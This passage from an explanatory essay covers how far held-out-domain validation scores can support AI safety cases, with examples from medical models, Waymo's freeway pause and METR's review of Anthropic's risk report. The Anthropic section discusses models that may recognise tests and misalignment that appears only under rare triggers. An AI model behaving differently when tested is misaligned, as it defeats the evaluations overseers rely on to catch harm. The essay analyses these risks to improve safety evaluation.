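| Domains passed, with no failures | Expected failure within the tested population | Expected failure over all use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 14.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 10.0% |

Going from five domains to 100 removes nearly all the expected failure within the tested population, but the total can't fall below 10%.

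The uniform prior may be too pessimistic, since it means expecting, before any test, that the model will fail in half of all domains. If the developer has good reason to expect failures in only 10% of domains, a similar calculation gives 1/(n + 10), and the total after five passes is 16% instead of 23%. After 100 passes, the total is about 11% under either prior.

Assuming that the system fails in all untested use may also be too pessimistic. If the developer applies the uniform prior there too, the expected total after five passes is about 18%. A pass in a sixth domain of the tested kind would lower this by 1.6 percentage points, about the same as the 1.7 points from a pass in a first domain from the untested part. After 100 passes, another pass in a domain of the tested kind would lower the total by less than 0.01 points, while a first pass in the untested part would still lower it by 1.7.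 A developer with many similar domains should therefore look for a different kind before adding more of the same.

The calculation depends on an estimate of u, and a developer may not know all the ways people will use the system. Records from an earlier product can help, as they did for deployment simulation.

### Limiting where the system runs

Developers can also reduce the untested share by restricting the system's use. Hodge and colleagues at the University of York recommend describing the intended conditions in writing, including limits such as the heaviest rain or strongest wind allowed. Engineers call this description the operational design domain, and any safety claim applies only inside it. For example, a Chinese road sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe.

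A system can still end up operating outside its documented limits, so Hodge and colleagues also recommend software that detects unfamiliar inputs while the system is running and can then call a human operator or switch to a safer mode. They want developers to set a measurable target for this detector, such as a minimum share of unfamiliar inputs caught at a given rate of false alarms.

If a detector catches 80% of the use outside the tested population, and people handle those cases safely, the untested share falls from 10% to 2%, and the expected failure rate after 100 passes falls from 10.9% to about 2.9%. If the detector also flags 5% of familiar cases, people must handle another 4.5% of all cases. In practice, detectors have the most trouble with unfamiliar inputs that look like familiar ones, and a person might miss those too. Some of the extra work will also be unnecessary, because unfamiliar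 inputs aren't always dangerous.

Hodge and colleagues also call for separate data for checking the final model, and for testers who are independent of its developers. This can conflict with leave-one-domain-out validation, which leaves no data for testing the final model, as the makers of the TriVerity infection test found. A developer with data from ten hospitals could keep two hospitals for an outside tester and use the other eight for leave-one-domain-out validation, though the model would be somewhat weaker.

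Clinical guidance, such as that of Collins and colleagues, focuses more on whether the people in the test represent the model's intended patients. Both approaches require the developer to say where the model will be used before deciding whether a score is good enough.

The first new sites after release provide the most relevant held-out data. A developer can start with a few sites and expand only if the results agree with the forecast. Lee and colleagues recommend updating the safety case with these results. They point out that many AI products use another company's language model, and that company may change the model without notice, so a score from before the change may no longer apply.

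### Main evidence or a way to find faults

Some people would accept a held-out-domain score as the main evidence of performance within a declared operating domain. Before release, it is often the only direct measurement of how the system performs at sites it hasn't trained on. Its assumptions are explicit, so others can challenge them, and monitoring can catch some of the errors. Medical statisticians who use internal-external cross-validation hold a similar view, though they would also want to see calibration and the effect on patients.

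Others would use held-out domains only to find faults. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives the reasoning for this position, although it is about safety cases for advanced AI in general. It objects that developers call such systems safe because tests found nothing wrong. It argues that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and that tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one step among many. It also warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that approves whatever the developer has built.

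The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because engineers can predict many engine failures from the design, while developers of modern AI models, as Lee and colleagues note, discover what a model can do only after training it. Other kinds of evidence also have gaps. *Safety Cases* (2024) rated a range of arguments for the safety of advanced AI by how practical they are, how much confidence they could provide, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

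The weight a safety case should give a held-out-domain score depends largely on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone would notice in time. For an ECG model whose results a cardiologist checks, a good score across many typical hospitals could reasonably be the main evidence. For a model that could cause a catastrophe before anyone intervened, a good average over past domains is too weak to be the main evidence, however many domains it covers.

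### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much longer record than most AI systems, and it comes from real use rather than validation. Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

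On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

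Waymo says these incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a crash count would not include them. The crash record is therefore weak evidence that the cars respect road closures, though it is good evidence that they crash less than people do. A rare situation also has little effect on an average. If one mile in 10,000 passed through a construction zone, and the cars crashed ten times as often there, their overall crash rate would rise by only 0.09%.

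California had allowed Waymo's cars on freeways, and freeways have roadworks, so construction zones were inside the area where Waymo had permission to drive. An average score can therefore be unreliable even within the declared operating domain. The developer also has to list the dangerous situations inside the domain and test each one. Leaving out one city at a time wouldn't do this, because each city's average would mostly reflect ordinary driving.

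Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, corrective changes and a pause. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July. The regulator said the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes. Bryan Reimer of MIT, who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier.

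None of this shows that the crash record is wrong. Waymo still offers rides on city streets, but California will keep the freeway restrictions until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The regulator thus required separate evidence that freeway driving is safe.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument much like a safety case. It concerns the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, causes a catastrophe in a high-stakes setting. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in February.

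Two of the argument's eight numbered claims cover different kinds of hidden misalignment. Anthropic claims that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour without Anthropic knowing. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. This distinction is sensible because tests in many different settings will probably reveal behaviour that occurs everywhere, unless the model hides it, but can easily miss behaviour with a rare trigger. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

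Anthropic supports the first of these claims with four kinds of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the new models, and tests of those models. These sources can share a weakness. If the models recognise tests, both the experience with earlier models and the new tests could be too reassuring. The same problem arises when a developer counts related hospitals as independent.

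METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

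The reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not most of its argument. Their own reason will become weaker as models improve. If the next model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic will need much better evidence that the model won't try to, or that safeguards would stop it, and good behaviour in more tests of the same kind would add little.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

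Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify. She thinks outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence instead of checking structured safety cases, and should publish as much of that evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publishing more evidence would also help people judge a held-out-domain score.

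### What to report beside the score

A developer who puts a held-out-domain score in a safety case should also report:

- the score and number of test cases for every domain, along with a prediction range for the next one
- how they chose the domains, which ones they excluded and why, and which ones are related
- whether they used the scores to choose the model, and how the deployed system differs from the models they tested
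- which held-out domains may have been in the pretraining data
- the declared operating domain, the dangerous situations within it, and an estimate of how much use no test covers
- separate results from people who tried to break the finished system
- what they will monitor after release, and which results would make them restrict or withdraw the system
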